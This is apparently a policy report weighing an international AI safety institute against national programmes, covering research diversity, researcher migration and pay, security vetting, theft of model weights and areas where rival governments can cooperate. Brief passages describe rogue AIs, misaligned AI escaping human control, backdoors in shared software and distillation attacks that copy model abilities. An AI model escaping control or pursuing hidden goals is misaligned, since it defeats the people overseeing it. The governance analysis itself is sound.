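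Larger groups also gained little from limiting communication, even when the treatments were almost identical. Groups of 100 researchers that shared everything got the right answer 99.12% of the time, compared with 100% for groups whose members spoke only to neighbours. But the groups that shared everything took an average of 20 rounds, compared with 1,977 for the others.

Limiting communication therefore helps only when the problem is difficult, there are few researchers, and each collects little data at a time. Some AI safety questions may meet these conditions, particularly if only a handful of institutes have access to a new model. Rosenstock and colleagues acknowledge that two experiments with people found some evidence of a similar effect. But they think there are better remedies than withholding data, such as demanding more evidence before dropping a theory or having some researchers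 keep testing unpopular ones.

A national programme with its own budget could read everything an international institute publishes and still spend another three years on an approach the institute had abandoned. A laboratory that relied on the institute for all its money would find it much harder to continue that work.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, proposed an international network of several laboratories that would share their progress. The laboratories would develop AI systems to defend people against "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not a person gave them those goals. Bengio also wants strong regulation, but expects some countries to have weak rules and some criminals to ignore the rules.

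The laboratories would be in several democracies, and governments would provide most of the money, but they would be independent nonprofits, so no single government could direct them. Bengio worries that a government might use advanced AI to gain military or economic power over other countries, or to suppress its opponents at home. A company would have its own reasons to put safety second. For example, an AI that can't act by itself is safer but has fewer commercial uses. The member countries would negotiate the funding and forbid the laboratories from seeking military or economic dominance.

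Bengio gives several reasons for having more than one laboratory. If democracy collapsed in one country, the others would still have AI of similar power. If one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, it would face several good AIs that were at least as capable, so the network would have no single point of failure. He also thinks research goes faster when groups pursue different approaches and build on each other's progress. He notes that only a few laboratories made the early advances behind deep learning, which modern AI relies on.

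An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories and set their rules and safety standards. It might also pool their compute and some of their funding. Bengio wants it to work with a body that represents all countries, including those outside the network, and expects some safety methods to be shared with everyone.

Most of the research would stay secret, shared only among the laboratories. If they published their defences, attackers could design ways around them, and a rogue AI with internet access could read the papers too. Outside scientists couldn't check the work, so any replication would have to come from within the network, but each additional site would give thieves another place to steal from.

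Two of the benefits Bengio describes are also in tension. The laboratories have to share their advances to keep their systems equally capable, but sharing makes the systems more similar. If a rogue AI resulted from a hidden flaw in a training method that every laboratory used, the AIs meant to stop it might have the same flaw, in which case five laboratories would offer little more protection than one.

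The network could reduce this danger by paying at least one laboratory to develop its defences by a different method, even if those defences were somewhat less capable. Bengio allows for different approaches in his plan but doesn't explain who would keep them different. The umbrella organisation could do this, but if it also controlled all the compute, it could itself become a single point of failure. Bengio wants independent laboratories partly to avoid putting them all under one strong authority, so he would presumably want limits on what the organisation could withhold.

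### Would national programmes really try different things?

Countries with separate budgets can take different approaches, but they won't necessarily do so. A minister who wants credit for being first has a reason to follow the most fashionable approach, much like the competing firms and scientists that Dasgupta and Maskin studied. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* concludes that uncertainty can justify some duplication among companies, but that competition may produce too much of it.

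AI research has shown signs of this crowding. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) examined the topics of AI papers posted online. Their variety increased as deep learning spread, then levelled off and perhaps began to fall. Companies concentrated on a narrower set of techniques than universities and public bodies, while smaller academic institutions seemed to help preserve variety. The study is old and didn't compare national funders, but it suggests that a government wanting new approaches should be wary of giving all its money to the largest laboratories or to companies' partners.

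AI can also cause shared mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, describes the concern that institutions using the same model will make the same errors and lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. Research programmes in five countries could have this problem if they all used one company's model to design experiments or check results.

Two programmes may fail together just because the question was difficult, so it can be hard to tell how serious the problem is. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes this point about AI models that give similar answers. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong 68% of the time. But if half the questions are easy enough that both models always get them right, and each independently gets 60% of the rest right, the figure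 rises to 76%, even though neither model influenced the other.

The cause of shared failures matters to a funder because the remedy depends on it. If five national programmes failed because they all copied the same method, one of them could try a different one. If the problem was very hard, changing methods might not help, and governments might do better to wait for new tools.

Kitcher suggests that national loyalties can sometimes help keep a neglected approach alive. But some planning is needed too, as when European physicists agreed which machines CERN and DESY would each build. An international AI body could similarly publish a list of what each national programme is trying, and fund promising approaches that nobody has chosen.

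### When an experiment is too expensive for one country

Variety is of little use if none of the programmes has the resources to run a proper experiment. In another version of Kitcher's model, a method makes little progress until enough researchers work on it. If a single method would need the entire workforce to reach its full potential, everyone should work on the most promising one.

Suppose five countries each have 20 to spend, and every experiment has an independent 40% chance of success.

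| Cost of one experiment | Chance of at least one success if countries work separately | Experiments they can afford together | Chance of success together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92% | 5 | 92% |
| 50 | 0% | 2 | 64% |
| 100 | 0% | 1 | 40% |

If an experiment costs 20, pooling the money adds nothing, and it might reduce the chance of success if a central committee gave everyone the same method. If an experiment costs 50, no country can afford one alone, so the countries should pool their money but pay for two different experiments. They have to agree on a single approach only when one experiment would take all their money. This fits Scherer's finding that, where the results of research vary widely, the best number of attempts falls as each becomes more expensive.

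For most rich countries, small experiments on existing models belong near the top of the table, safety research that needs large training runs is closer to the middle, and training a frontier model is near the bottom.

A joint computing centre would let countries run expensive experiments without giving up control of their research. To protect variety, it could reserve some computing time for projects that its reviewers ranked second or third, and give each national programme a guaranteed share of the rest to use as it chooses.

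## Where would the researchers come from, and would their home countries lose them?

A joint computing centre can serve researchers wherever they live, but a central AI laboratory would have to persuade them to move. They might do better work together, but their home countries would have fewer people to teach students, advise ministers and study how AI behaves in local languages and hospitals. Frazier describes how such losses build up when companies hire professors, because universities then offer fewer AI classes and fewer students graduate with the skills to replace them. An international institute that hired the same professors could have the same effect.

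### What researchers gain from working close together

The main evidence for gathering researchers in one place comes from American patents. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) used data on 109,846 inventors. The ten largest clusters had 69% of the country's computer science inventors and 77% of those in semiconductors. Moretti compared the same person's output in smaller and larger clusters, so the results don't simply reflect better inventors choosing larger clusters.

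Moretti found that inventors in a cluster twice as large produced about 5% more patents a year (an elasticity of about 0.07). He estimated that spreading inventors evenly across American cities would cut the country's patents by about 11%. In Rochester, New York, Kodak's decline roughly halved the local cluster after 1996, and inventors at other firms there became about a fifth less productive than inventors elsewhere. That gap is far larger than the general estimate would predict, so Rochester probably had other problems too.

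If the general estimate held for AI, merging ten groups of 80 researchers into one group of 800 would raise their output by about 17%. That would be like hiring another 135 people, which is useful but not decisive. Moretti's clusters are whole cities, so the gain would also depend on the institute's location. Researchers joining an institute in London would have thousands of colleagues nearby even without counting the institute's own staff.

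There are several reasons to be careful with these figures. Inventors may move to a big cluster when their careers are already taking off, which would exaggerate the benefit of moving. The patents date from before 2007, when working with distant colleagues was harder, and patents are a poor measure of research on AI's risks. The 11% is also a national total. An inventor who leaves Ohio for California still pays taxes to the American government and can still advise it. Portugal may lose both the taxes and the advice if a researcher leaves for an institute in Geneva.

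Working in a large team doesn't always require moving. In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) cite a study of papers from 1900 to 2011 in which larger teams' papers consistently had more impact. One successful institution they name is the collaboration that first detected gravitational waves, and its members work around the world.

### Do home countries lose the people who leave?

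Economists used to describe skilled emigration mainly as a "brain drain". *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) describes a later idea, brain circulation, in which scientists train and work abroad and then bring their expertise home. It cites a 2013 study by Jonkers and Cruz-Castro, who found that experience abroad can affect scientists' collaborations and performance after they return.

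A few people can make a large difference in a young field. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025), a history of early computer weather forecasting, describes how the meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby moved from the United States to Sweden, and how students of the Japanese meteorologist Shigekata Syono left for America. Sweden began making regular computer forecasts in 1954, ahead of the United States.

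Most Chinese AI researchers who work in America seem to stay there. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China, worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were in China and three were elsewhere. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and went home to found Moonshot AI. Many American start-ups now build on Chinese models with public weights, including Moonshot's.

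Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution (2026) examined the careers of 356 researchers who had worked on papers by DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company. Most of the 80 who had ever had an American affiliation were now in China. This is consistent with Sheehan and Zhuang's result, because a Chinese company's staff will mostly be people who chose to work in China. The more useful finding is that 145 of the 271 researchers with known careers had never worked or studied outside China. A country with enough good universities and companies can produce leading AI researchers without sending them abroad.

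For a country without those advantages, a lot depends on how many researchers return. Suppose 100 researchers with 30 years of work ahead of them all spend the first three years abroad. If those who return are 20% more productive for the remaining 27 years than if they had stayed, about 93 must come back for their country to break even. If they are 50% more productive, about 74 are enough. If only ten return, as in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, each would have to be about eleven times as productive. Yang may have been that productive, but a science minister can't plan on it. The calculation leaves out what the country gains from the institute's findings and from emigrants who keep working with colleagues at home.

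### Where AI researchers work now

China trains far more of the leading researchers than it did a few years ago, and keeps more of them. Sheehan and Zhuang report that 29% of the researchers at NeurIPS in 2019 came from China, while only 11% worked there. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, which draws on an analysis by The Economist, reports that half of those at the 2025 conference had begun their careers in China, and that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers worked there. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* reports that China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined.

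Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a different dataset, which leaves out China and counts people who produce AI research, patents, datasets or models. The table shows some of its figures for 2025. Net flow is the number of these people arriving in a country minus the number leaving, as a twelve-month rolling average.

| Country | AI authors and inventors | Net flow |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +26.0 |
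| India | 50,460 | −16.9 |
| Germany | 48,520 | −2.4 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +5.2 |
| Canada | 31,450 | −7.1 |
| France | 18,820 | +0.1 |
| Switzerland | 9,980 | +0.3 |
| Denmark | 3,900 | +2.1 |

America's net inflow was about 325 in 2022, so it has lost most of that in three years. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, including 80% in the last year. Moves between countries by people with doctorates in any subject also fell by 19% in a year, according to BCG's *Top Talent Tracker Q2 2026* (2026), with English-speaking countries losing ground to continental Europe. A new institute in Europe might therefore find it easier to compete with America for recruits, but fewer people may be willing to move.

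There is no sign of a general shortage of AI researchers in these numbers. The eight EU countries in Stanford's data have about 120,000 between them, so an institute with 800 would need less than 1%. But the count defines AI researchers broadly. Far fewer people can find a hidden flaw in a frontier model, and companies want to hire them too.

### Would it hire from companies or from national programmes?

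An international institute competes for researchers with national programmes only if it hires people who would otherwise have worked for those programmes. If it hires people from companies instead, more people do public research.

Pay makes it difficult for public institutes to hire researchers from companies. OpenAI's stock awards average $1.5 million per employee across about 4,000 staff, according to Fore's *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (2026). Sanders and Schneier cite a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) pays most recruits to one of its technical teams between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its 2026 job advert, *Misuse Red Team*. One year of the Meta package would pay for around 300 people at the top of that range. The Alan Turing Institute (2026),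 Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised senior research posts at up to £58,482.

The British AI Security Institute can pay high salaries because it adds a "technical talent allowance" to ordinary civil service pay, which makes up nearly half of the total at the top level. An international institute would need similar freedom to set pay. CERN adjusts salaries each year by a formula based on living costs in Geneva and on civil servants' pay in Switzerland and the larger member states. Its provisional increase for 2026 was 1%, which would not help an AI institute much in competing with Meta for researchers.

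Companies pay so much partly for what researchers already know. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* points out that researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) describes evidence of "learning by hiring", in which firms gain technical know-how by recruiting engineers from rivals. A public institute could learn in the same way, although confidentiality agreements would limit what its recruits could share. It would probably learn more from a company's researcher than from a national institute's, because it could often get the national institute's methods by asking.

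Some people leave companies for public work. The British institute's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it offers them early access to unreleased models and direct influence on government. An international institute could attract similar people if companies gave it similar access. But people who have already given up a company salary to work for a national institute are especially likely to consider an international one. If it also paid salaries free of national income tax, as many international organisations do, it could outbid national institutes while still paying far less than companies.

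A new international institute would probably recruit more from universities and national institutes than from companies. Some of these recruits would not be a loss to national programmes, because they would soon have left for companies anyway. Sanders and Schneier cite a model based on nearly seven million papers. In it, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations.

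The institute might, for example, hire 100 people: 40 from companies, 30 from national AI institutes and 30 from universities. If half of the university recruits would otherwise have gone to companies, national programmes would lose 45 people and public research as a whole would gain 55. Governments could check the real figures if the institute published where its staff had worked before and surveyed them about what else they had considered.

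Sanders and Schneier want universities to raise pay for junior researchers, limit it for stars, and offer everyone more intellectual freedom, rather than have public institutions compete on pay. They cite evidence that industry jobs that let scientists publish can attract them at salaries about 20% lower than jobs that don't. Freedom to publish helps, but the pay gap between OpenAI and a public institute is much larger than 20%. It would probably win over people who were already close to choosing public research, who are the people national programmes most need to keep.

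### Sharing researchers instead of taking them

An international institute can avoid much of this competition by letting scientists keep their jobs at home, as CERN does on a large scale. CERN's *Personnel Statistics 2019* (2020) counts its staff separately from its "users", scientists who come to do experiments but work for universities and laboratories elsewhere. CERN had roughly 2,700 staff and about 12,000 users in 2019. Users draw their salaries from their own employers, and many also teach at home.

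CLAIRE, a group of European AI researchers, proposed a central hub that would host up to 800 researchers at a time but have no permanent academics, only support staff and computing facilities, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020). Leading scholars would get large grants in return for spending part of their time there. CLAIRE hoped this would reassure governments that feared a hub would undercut their national strategies. Other European researchers preferred a network with no centre.

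Home countries still lose research time when placements are temporary. If every scholar spent a quarter of the year at the hub, filling 800 places would take 3,200 scholars, and their home institutions would lose the equivalent of 800 full-time researchers. Each scholar would need to be a third more productive in the remaining nine months to make up for the absence. That seems possible for someone who returns with a new method or access to more compute, but not for everyone. The main advantage of short visits is that people are more likely to go home afterwards.

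More than 20 governments fund the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), which employs its scientists directly but limits most of their contracts to nine years. EMBL's *People processes places* reports that 81.1% of the laboratory's former staff and students are in Europe and 12.4% are in North America. These figures are encouraging for Europe as a whole, but they don't show how many people returned to their home countries, because a Portuguese biologist who takes a job in Munich counts as staying in Europe. The contract limit might also work less well for AI, because a biologist whose contract ends will often look for a university post, while an AI researcher may have an offer from OpenAI.

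Joint appointments could reduce the loss to home countries. A researcher who divides the week between the international institute and a home university doesn't need to find a new job to return, and students keep their teacher. However, both employers have to agree on pay, publication and who owns the results. National institutes can also second staff to an international one for a year or two and keep their posts open.

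With remote computing, researchers would not need to move. EGI (2026), a federation of computing providers for researchers, lists 14,058 users and about 2.09 billion processor hours in its report on CERN, equivalent to about 238,000 processors running all year. Physicists use much of this kind of computing to analyse data they could not have collected at home. AI researchers could run whole experiments from their own offices. But they would miss some of the informal contact that may explain Moretti's results, and developers might not allow remote access to the weights of their most sensitive models.

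### Who could work there?

National institutes can hire foreigners for much of their work. UK AISI can employ people of almost any nationality in technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page, although other roles have stricter rules. Security vetting is a bigger obstacle. The two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. UK AISI's *Research Scientist* advert for work on chemical and biological risks requires applicants to be eligible for the highest clearance, which largely restricts the job to British nationals. Frazier notes that an executive order from the 1970s limits the US federal government's hiring of non-citizens.

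An international institute should have a wider choice of researchers for work that isn't secret. EMBL's *Annual report* shows that people from outside its member states filled 631 of its 1,990 full-time-equivalent posts in 2025, nearly a third. But EMBL does mostly open biology. An AI institute that tested whether models could help people build weapons would want to vet its staff, partly to prevent theft, and would probably depend on member governments to do the checks. Each member would then have to trust the others' vetting. A rule requiring ten years' residence in the host country would exclude nearly everyone who had moved there to join.

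One solution is to leave the most sensitive tests to national institutes, whose governments can already give staff the security clearance they need. The international institute could develop general methods with a multinational staff, and national teams could complement its work by applying those methods to dangerous material.

Visas matter too, even for open research. Sheehan and Zhuang write that American restrictions and long delays after 2018 left Chinese students unsure whether they could finish their degrees. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt the American government had racially profiled them. An institute's host country could promise in the founding agreement to admit staff and visitors of every nationality. If the host would not admit Chinese citizens, the institute would lose access to a large share of the world's best researchers,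 whatever salaries it offered.

### Countries with few AI researchers

Losing the same number of people harms a small research community much more than a large one. If 20 researchers left to join an international institute, Germany would lose about 0.04% of its 48,520 AI authors and inventors, while a country with 40 specialists would lose half of them. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) argues that emigration makes it even harder to develop AI in the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere that together have most of the world's people but little of its AI industry. It cites an estimate that 42% of top AI researchers move abroad.

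A country's first few AI experts are likely to be its most valuable, because its government needs somebody who can understand and apply what others discover. International organisations often try to spread posts fairly among their members, but giving each country the same number would take the largest share of researchers from the countries with the fewest. Refusing to hire people from those countries would be worse, since it would deny them a good job because of where they were born.

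It would be better to offer researchers from these countries several short visits, with remote access to compute between them, and to pay their universities for replacement teachers. The researchers would still need a reason to go home. One who returned to a university with no salary to offer, no students and a poor internet connection would probably leave again. The visits would be worth much more to a country with even a small AI programme of its own, where returning researchers could use what they had learned.

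## Is AI research easier to secure in one institution or in several?

Visiting researchers are supposed to take new methods home from an international AI institute. But if one takes home a copy of the institute's most capable model, a rival may get the result of years of work for almost nothing. A thief could also remove the model's safeguards and pass copies to anyone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes protecting model weights from the most skilled attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

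No theft of AI model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). That may be partly luck. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* summarises a December 2026 Financial Times report in which assessors put both companies at or below level three on a five-level scale for protecting weights, developed by the American research organisation RAND. That level of protection may be enough to stop criminals, but probably not a government like China's. Former officials had already told Congress that American agencies were falling behind China's efforts to steal technology, according to DiMolfetta's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

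Governments could respond by moving the most sensitive work into one heavily guarded institution, or by helping several institutions to guard themselves better.

### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2024) examines how merging the West's separate attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect racing, the concentration of power and information security. AGI is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do. The merged project it considers would work closely with the American government, so its conclusions apply to an international institution only by extension, and hardly at all to one that doesn't build advanced models.

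Merging would reduce racing between Western companies, which might otherwise neglect safety to get ahead. The gain might not be large, because regulation could also restrain the companies, and teams inside a single project could still race each other. Competition also has some safety benefits, because rival companies examine each other's systems and may publish safety research to look more responsible.

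The effect of merging American AI projects on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose the United States is a year ahead. If pooling all its chips puts it another six months ahead, it can stop for up to 18 months to work on safety without falling behind. But if China responds by merging its own projects and also gains six months, the lead is still a year and everyone has less time to prepare. A merged American project might also be slower and less inventive than separate companies. If politicians had justified it as a way of beating China, they would find it harder to pause it.

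Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that merging would concentrate power. No competitor would have the expertise to expose misconduct by the merged project, and its managers would have less reason to sell their best models to the rest of the world. The managers would probably also be closer to the president, who can pay more attention to one project than to five. In the worst case, a small group could use the project's AI to seize permanent control of the country.

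Rules might prevent this. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that Congress give a board of technical experts the power to approve or block the training of new models, and that a separate team audit how the project manages its risks. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that companies could also adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, but they doubt that such rules would hold once the project had become very powerful. Unlike a company with rivals, a monopoly could change its policy and keep its best model to itself without the risk of losing customers.

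They tentatively conclude that the danger from concentrated power probably outweighs the benefits of merging. They say they could easily be wrong, for example if governments could secure only a single project well enough, or if China didn't speed up in response. The conclusion also depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many estimates. Someone who thinks it much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for a little less racing.

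The argument about power is the strongest part of their analysis because merging removes competitors whatever China does. Their conclusions about racing and theft depend much more on guesses about how China would react.

### The chance of a theft

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project would be harder to steal from but a more valuable target, and that it isn't clear which effect is larger.

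Suppose three laboratories each have a 10% chance of having their model weights stolen. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A single institution would be safer than the three together only if its own risk were below 27%, which is still more than twice the risk at any one laboratory.

This assumes that every stolen model does the same harm. That is roughly true if the thieves are terrorists and any of the three models would help them build a weapon. But a rival government might want only the best model. If one of the three laboratories has it, the chance of losing it is 10%, so a single institution would be more secure only if its own risk were below 10%. Hadshar and Davidson also think merging is more likely to keep weights from other thieves than from China, but their reason is that China is more skilled than most thieves and would have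 a stronger motive to steal from a merged Western project.

The figure of 27% also depends on how well governments protect the laboratories and on whether they share any weaknesses.

| Three separate laboratories | Chance that at least one loses its weights |
|---|---|
| 10% risk each, independent | 27% |
| 10% risk each, including a 5% chance that a shared flaw exposes all three | 19% |
| 4% risk each, independent | 12% |

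All three laboratories might share a flaw, such as a fault in a chip they all use. If each laboratory's own risk of theft stays the same, a shared flaw makes a theft from at least one of them less likely, but thieves who find the flaw can steal from all three.

Hadshar and Davidson argue that the American government could provide or require strong security at several projects, which corresponds to the bottom row, where all three laboratories are better protected. Hadshar has said she expects the government could protect between two and five projects to level four on RAND's scale, and perhaps level five. Two years later, the ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that the government had not done so, although they don't show that it couldn't.

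Companies have a reason to delay improving their security. Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both firms' security, said improving it would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what employees can see. That could slow development, and a company that did it alone might fall behind. If the government required every company to do it, none would fall behind its domestic competitors as a result.

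A single institution's risk could also rise well above 10%. In Hadshar's example, the government merges three laboratories of 100 employees each and expands the new institution to 1,000 people to beat China. If every 100 employees bring a 10% risk of theft, 1,000 bring a risk of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To get back to the three separate laboratories' combined risk of 27%, the institution would have to cut the risk per person by about 70% or give only 300 people access to the weights. Limiting access is probably easier, since most staff can use a model without being able to copy it. The calculation also overstates the effect of size, because some thieves break in without help from staff.

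A large project would also attract more determined thieves. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at almost everything. Supporters of such a race assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. The paper argues that, if they are right, other governments would see a national project as a threat to their survival. They would have good reason to spy on the project and perhaps to attack its data centres, and it would be too big to hide. This argument depends on the assumption of a decisive advantage, which the paper adopts without defending. But even a government that doubted the assumption might take AGI more seriously after seeing the United States merge all its projects.

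### When several governments own the laboratory

China would have less reason to steal AI research if it belonged to an international project, because it would already share in the results. A project limited to the United States and its allies would not reduce that motive and might strengthen it.

Joint ownership creates other risks. Each member would want a guarantee of its share, and the obvious one is a copy of the weights. Suppose ten members each hold a copy with a 3% chance of theft, and the central laboratory has a 10% chance of losing the original. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.9 × 0.97¹⁰), or about 34%, which is higher than the chance for the three separate laboratories.

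The members could instead keep the weights in a few places and let each other check the security there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests this as a way to monitor how countries use AI, but warns that protection against the most capable governments could take many years to develop.

Members would then use the model remotely, but they could still copy some of its abilities. In September 2026, American agencies accused six companies based in China of extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The technique, distillation, trains one model on another's answers without needing its weights. An institute could limit how many questions each member asks, but governments that had paid for a model would expect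 to use it.

Unlike a national body, an international one also has to share among its members information that each would normally keep secret. A British institute can use confidential details of Britain's power grid to test whether an AI model could attack it. A joint institute would have to show other countries' staff those details or do without them.

Suppose a government would gain 5 from foreign help with a secret test and lose 50 if the test leaked, and each partner has a 2% chance of leaking it.

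| Partners | Chance of a leak | Expected loss | Worth sharing for a gain of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.0 | Yes |
| 5 | 10% | 4.8 | Barely |
| 19 | 32% | 15.9 | No |

This may be one reason Britain and the United States could test unreleased models together in 2024, while members of a 20-member body might share only secrets whose loss they could tolerate. More partners can offer more help, but with 19 partners instead of one, the gain would have to more than triple to justify the risk.

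Joint ownership offers some protection against the concentration of power. A president who controlled an American project might have to persuade other governments before misusing an international one. That protection would be weak if one member supplied most of the money and chips and hosted the data centres. If members also closed their own projects, nobody outside would have the expertise to notice misconduct. Hadshar and Davidson had the same worry about a national monopoly. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed safeguards for a joint project, but they too would have to keep working after the project became very powerful.

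### What rivals can safely share

Plenty of useful research doesn't involve guarding a frontier model. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider which safety research countries such as the United States and China could do together. They look for four dangers in joint research: it might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal unrelated secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

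| Area | Example | Main danger | How hard to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much compute went into training a model | Inspectors learn how a data centre protects itself | Easier |
| Protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | Countries push for rules that favour their own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster | A member uses it to develop something harmful | Harder |
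| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can attack computer networks | Testers reveal secrets or ways to make AI more capable | Harder |

Verification is relatively safe because it confirms what a country has already claimed and need not reveal much else. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly over each other's territory with approved sensors of limited resolution. Governments are also more likely to trust a verification device that their own scientists helped to design. But one government might secretly build in a way to cheat, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws.

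Protocols mostly set out what the participants already know. Countries could agree on standards for protecting weights without describing their own defences, as they have for encryption. Bucknall and colleagues class joint reviews of existing research with protocols, and mention one on advanced AI that involved 30 countries, including the United States and China. An assessment panel of the kind Frazier prefers is therefore among the safest projects for rivals to run together. The danger is political, because governments may try to influence the panel's conclusions.

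The risk of sharing infrastructure varies more. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which are software for testing AI models, reveal little about either country. A shared computing cluster is riskier because a member could use it to train a harmful model, although the other members would be more likely to notice than if the model were trained on a national cluster.

The risk of working with rivals varies most in research on evaluations. Rivals can work together fairly safely on tests for bias or false statements, and they need each other's help to test models in many languages. But to find out the worst that a model could do, testers need techniques for getting its best performance, and these can also make AI more useful. For example, researchers found that models did much better at many tasks when told to "think step by step".

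Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out cooperation in the harder areas. They assess the dangers by argument, not measurement, and leave the size of the benefits for other researchers to study. Rivals might use their ranking to decide where to start cooperating, but a risky project could still be worth more than a safe one.

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. According to research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, discussed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), sharing more complex nuclear safety technology required closer cooperation and much more trust. Similarly, a government could publish an AI safety method that takes a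 few pages to explain, but would hesitate to share one that works only with a company's confidential training code.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that joint safety research might succeed even if other kinds of cooperation fail, because every country has an interest in others keeping their AI under control. Some of the groundwork exists, although agreeing on what to study is easier than sharing the results. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Huawei and ByteDance, contributed to the new edition of the Singapore research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues' *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They named risk thresholds, verification and some evaluations as areas where competitors could cooperate without giving up much, as Boeing and Airbus do on air safety.

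*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China go further and tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become. This could build trust and help each country judge whether the other was close to something dangerous. It could also help an attacker choose targets, so it would probably have to follow years of more modest cooperation.

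### The code-breaking scare of 2026

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told American officials about unexpectedly fast progress in the mathematics behind encryption. The officials included staff of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes. In December 2026 the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it. It isn't clear whether all of them did.

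The NSA denied slowing down technology and said it was helping to defend the companies from foreign intelligence services, which were targeting their "models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). According to *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, the agency was reportedly considering rules under which researchers might need American security clearances for sensitive work on AI and cryptography, and the NSA might see any significant code-breaking discovery first.

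An international institute probably could not work under such rules. Other governments would not want to pay for discoveries that the NSA saw before they did, and many of their scientists couldn't get American clearance. If the institute was outside the United States and ignored the rules, American companies might be unable to share their work with it.

The episode also gives some support to Hadshar and Davidson's view that a government can be heavily involved in AI without merging all the projects. The NSA was dealing with at least three companies at once. It also examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, according to VandeHei. But the companies' low security ratings show that a government can supervise several projects without making them safe from theft.

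### Which work to share and which to keep at home

Most risk research can be open and international. Rivals can jointly develop ways to verify agreements, review the evidence on AI's dangers and study how models behave in different languages. They can also study open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues report estimates that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so an institute could examine fairly recent AI without having to guard any weights. It would still need to be careful about publishing new ways to misuse these models.

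A joint computing centre for scientists can be fairly open too, as long as it checks who its users are and doesn't store the weights of frontier models. Members could keep their most sensitive experiments on national machines.

The need for secrecy and the need to vet staff are both reasons to leave the most sensitive model tests to national institutes and the general methods to an international body. Researchers are working on secure environments that would let outsiders run a test without seeing confidential data. If these become reliable, a joint body could do more of the testing.

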